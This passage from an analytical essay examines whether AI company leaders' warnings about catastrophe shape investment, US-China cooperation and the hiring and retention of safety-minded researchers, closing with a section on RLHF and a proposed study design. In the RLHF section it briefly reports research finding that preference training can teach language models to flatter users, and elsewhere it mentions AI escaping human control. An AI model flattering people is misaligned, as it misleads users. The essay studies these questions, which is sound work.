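Much of the later spending has an ordinary commercial explanation. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* attributes the technology companies' investment partly to the benefits for their cloud businesses and partly to demand for AI that exceeded supply. It also cites an OpenAI employee's estimate that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that cheaper intelligence had increased spending, because each dollar now bought a more valuable model. He thought the cost of a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four each year, while spending rose about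 tenfold.

The behaviour of the largest investors supports this explanation. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta spent heavily although their leaders played down the danger. Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold in the first eight months of 2026, which would have attracted investors even if its chief executive had never mentioned extinction.

Revenue and better models do not fully explain investment in AI companies. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without a product. Its investors were paying for his reputation and a claim about superintelligence, and the company's name itself refers to the danger. At companies that do sell AI, the unexplained part is spending that exceeds current demand. An investor who expects AGI would fund this spending for longer than one who expects only better office software.

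Asked at the Council on Foreign Relations what could stop AI progress, Amodei included a fall in the stock market caused by a belief that the technology would not advance. Companies would then lack capital, and the belief would become self-fulfilling. If he is right, any leader who persuades investors that AI is about to become immensely powerful helps to make that happen. Talk of AGI probably matters most to investment, and it might raise just as much money without any mention of catastrophe.

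### Shared danger as a reason to cooperate

Talk of catastrophe can also help rivals to restrain each other. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 alongside the United States, and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limited AI's capabilities, but both show that rival governments can agree about a danger they share.

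Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he supported talks with China but was not especially optimistic, because AI's economic and military value made it hard to imagine either side slowing much. He was more hopeful about cooperation on the narrower danger of AI escaping human control, which threatens both countries. He said this risk still seemed speculative to most people, but strong evidence that it was imminent might make more collaboration possible.

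The Cold War gives his view some support. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They had been warned about nuclear war for years, but they reached these agreements after nearly fighting one. Each could also see that its own restraint made war less likely, the condition that does not hold in Tan's model.

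Campaigners already use the leaders' words to argue for cooperation. Scher and colleagues, who argue for a halt led by the United States and China, quote Amodei, Altman and Musk on the danger. Under their draft agreement, inspectors would locate AI chips and monitor their use, and each country could also gather its own intelligence, so neither would have to trust the other. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that the United States would have to give up its lead.

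In the small model, inspections of this kind let each rival see that the other is holding back, which a warning alone can't do. A leader who wants his warning to encourage such restraint would have to tell governments that the danger is shared and that a halt could be checked. Amodei's support for tighter chip controls makes it harder for Chinese officials to interpret his warning that way.

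## Effects on the careers of safety-minded researchers

A company head who sounds worried about AI may attract researchers as well as investors. Critics argue that these recruits then help to make AI more capable. Their argument has three steps, which need different evidence:

1. A leader's warnings influence where people choose to work. To show this, a study would need people with several offers of similar pay and prestige who chose differently because of the warnings.
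2. The recruit's work makes AI more capable. This requires a record of what recruits worked on, and an estimate of how much later the same advances would have come without them.
3. The recruit would otherwise have done something safer. This requires a comparison with similar people who did not join.

Suppose Anthropic hires 100 researchers, 20 of whom join only because of its leaders' candour about catastrophic risk. If 14 of those 20 would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, candour has brought only six people into frontier AI. Hiring the other 14 speeds up AI only if Anthropic makes better use of them than its rivals would have.

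### Hiring and retention

The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the firm counted how many people who joined a company between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that in August 2025 SignalFire also compared arrivals with departures among engineers. Fortune (2026) reports that Zeki, a data company, counted only research and advanced engineering staff.

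| Company | Still there after two years | Engineers hired per departure (SignalFire, 2025) | Research and advanced engineering staff hired per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and Fortune (2025) reports a ratio of almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic. These moves do little to support the recruitment argument, because the engineers already worked at frontier companies.

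The retention figures don't closely follow the leaders' candour either. Altman had warned of extinction, yet OpenAI kept a much smaller share of its staff than DeepMind. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is only two percentage points, or four employees in a group of 200. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because the companies are small and young. SignalFire's August report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the leaders in keeping top engineers, and none of them is known for talk of catastrophe.

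Even a large and reliable lead for Anthropic would not show that its mission was the reason. Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, told Mint that job seekers name Anthropic as their dream company more than any other, and she credited its outspokenness about safety. But programmers also liked using Claude, and Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University thought people want to work for whichever company has the best model at the time. SignalFire itself said people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic partly because Anthropic was "the hot new startup".

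The best evidence that the mission motivates staff is that some Anthropic employees turned down enormous offers from Meta in 2025. Amodei, who refused to match the offers, said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission" and that this could not be bought. But anyone who stayed also kept shares in a company then worth $170 billion, which investors valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed. Staying paid very well, though nobody could have been sure then that it would.

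About 96% of Anthropic's staff held shares worth more than $1 million by the time of the listing, according to an estimate reported by CNN and cited in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report. The founder of the company that made the estimate said staff stayed because they knew how much they would lose by leaving. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* calculates that shares made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's staff costs in a recent quarter.

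Amodei has worried about this too. Anthropic asks applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The question probably puts off a few people who care only about money, but an applicant who wants the job can easily guess the answer Anthropic wants.

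### What recruits work on

Many new employees don't do research. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found in March 2026 that openings for people who sell AI and bring it to customers were increasing fast. Salespeople help make models smarter indirectly, because the revenue they bring in pays for computing power.

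It has also become harder to say how much one more engineer contributes. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Each recruit now speeds up AI much more than before if the company lacks people to direct the models, but adds very little if fewer people would be enough.

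### Why researchers say they joined, stayed or left

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had led research on AI risk, to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have at some of its competitors, because he thought better of its attitude to safety. This supports the claim that a company's reputation influences where people worried about AI risk choose to work. But a researcher with friends inside a company can judge its attitude without relying on the chief executive's speeches.

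Carlsmith accepts much of the case against his decision. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in the disaster. He admits that owning shares could distort his judgement, and that the company may be taking too much of the talent in AI safety. One reader complained that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

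He joined because he thinks working there may be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He thinks the decision could be right even if Anthropic as a whole did not do good, so long as his own work did. But he believes the company probably does more good than harm, and that a world without it would be worse. In a footnote he adds that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. The world might well be worse without Anthropic if they would all be at OpenAI, but it might be better if many would be testing models for governments.

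Carlsmith left safer work, but he isn't a clear example of the harm critics describe. His new job is to decide how Claude should behave. That work may reduce the danger, but it may also make Claude more pleasant to use and so help Anthropic sell it.

In 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It had published 12 of them when the Czech site smartmania.cz described the series in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because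 DeepMind pays her.

Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are overrepresented. The interviews show that some people stay because they are concerned about the danger, but not how many do, or whether a leader's warnings first drew them in.

Public resignation letters have a similar bias, because people who leave for better pay rarely publish one. CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026) quotes the former head of a safeguards research team at Anthropic, who wrote that "the world is in peril". That autumn David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was not especially worried about extinction. His complaint was about OpenAI's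 culture, so a company can lose safety staff over its conduct whatever its leader says about extinction.

### How the career advice has changed

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good through their work, has struggled for years with whether to recommend jobs at frontier AI companies. Its guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), answers "it's complicated". The original version said that many roles could do a lot to reduce risk, according to a summary 80,000 Hours wrote for an online forum. A major revision in August 2024 changed this to "some roles". By then, several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, complaining of a lack of support.

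The revised guide says the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards dangerous AI, including jobs in fundraising, marketing and human resources. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they greatly trust the company. It is much more favourable to jobs in safety research, company safety policy and protecting models from theft.

The 80,000 Hours guide also says that people worried about catastrophe should much prefer a company that acknowledges the risk to one that doesn't. A leader's warnings can therefore influence recruits who never hear them, through advisers who have heard them. But the guide tells readers to look for expensive commitments as well as statements. 80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest here. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in the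 company.

Some of the guide's technical advice is outdated. It says that work done after a model's main training is less likely to speed up AI than building larger models, but later in 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its reasoning skill to that kind of work.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explained that AI had advanced faster than its author expected. The organisation has also begun to address people who already work at AI companies. Its *What should you do next?* tells them that their influence "may disappear soon". In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a transcript of the organisation's podcast, Rob Wiblin urges them to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out.

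### The case for working inside

Researchers at a frontier company can study the most capable models before anyone outside can use them. Universities can't easily replace that access. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* estimated that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Places outside the companies are also scarce. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. So if a company hires someone from a non-profit, another applicant can fill the vacancy, though perhaps a less experienced one.

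Staff can also press their employers to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories to the July statement of the same name. Of 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's signatories equalled about a tenth of its workforce that September. If the worried people among the signatories had refused to work at these companies, the statement would have had fewer signatures and the companies would have employed more people who saw no reason to sign.

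Wiblin argues that this pressure works partly because companies fear that their staff will conclude they are "the bad guys", which would make hiring harder. But he also describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings that autumn. It gave each a different reason, then said there had been a larger breach of trust that it would not specify. Staff who expect similar treatment will probably say less. Of the people who signed the July statement, 267 did so anonymously.

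A sceptical forum post, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, argues that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, and that secrecy agreements might stop him from sharing what he learns. The first point also weakens the recruitment argument, because someone who adds very little to a large company's safety work may also add very little to its progress. The danger would then come from many people joining, which a famous leader's warnings could bring about.

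People who have worked at AI companies can warn the public with more authority after they leave. Coxon's resignation drew the attention it did because he had worked for two of the companies he accused. Critics of recruiting safety-minded researchers should count such warnings as a benefit, minus whatever the person did to advance AI before leaving.

### One technique, two effects

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard that subtraction is. Paul Christiano led its invention at OpenAI, as a way to teach AI goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. He and colleagues including Amodei described it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In one experiment, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. A program used about 900 of these choices to learn how to score the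 robot's movements, and the robot practised until it scored well.

With language models, people compare two answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, gives answers A and B the scores r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>. It predicts that people will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

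*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and his colleagues at OpenAI, found that models trained with human feedback made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text. People also preferred the answers of one trained model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same training made the models more truthful and much more useful, and months later OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, which started the AI boom.

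Even the safety benefit was mixed, because training a model on people's choices between answers can teach it to flatter them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that holding RLHF back would have delayed some progress but made it more abrupt later. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether he regretted inventing it.

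Whether Christiano's work on the technique was worthwhile depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose the technique brought dangerous AI forward by six months, and each of those months would have allowed safety work that cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Losing that time adds 1.2 points to the risk. The work was still worthwhile if the technique also cuts the risk from the eventual systems by 2 points, but it did harm if the cut is only 1 point. A recruit who joins to improve such a method can't know in advance whether his work will lower the overall risk or raise it.

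### Measuring the effect

A useful study would begin with people who have a job offer from an AI company. An independent research group would randomly send half of them a selection of the chief executive's warnings, and the other half equally long material about the company's research. If 60% of candidates normally accept, the study would need about 350 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. Anthropic alone has hired enough people since 2024 to make this possible. Many candidates will already know the views of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the study would probably underestimate the influence of his warnings, and the researchers should ask everyone beforehand what they have read.

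The researchers could learn what recruits would have done otherwise by following applicants who narrowly missed an offer. Someone who scored just below the company's cut-off should be much like someone who scored just above it. If most of these applicants were at rival AI companies two years later, hiring them would have added little to the industry's total talent. If most were at non-profits or government institutes, the critics would have a much stronger case.

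Outside experts would then judge each researcher's work without knowing where the researcher worked, scoring separately how much it advanced AI and how much it reduced the danger. The experts should include people who want a halt to AI development and people who don't. They should score the same work again five years later, because its effects may not be clear at first. In 2017 human feedback looked like a way to teach a robot to do backflips, but it later became a standard way to train chatbots.
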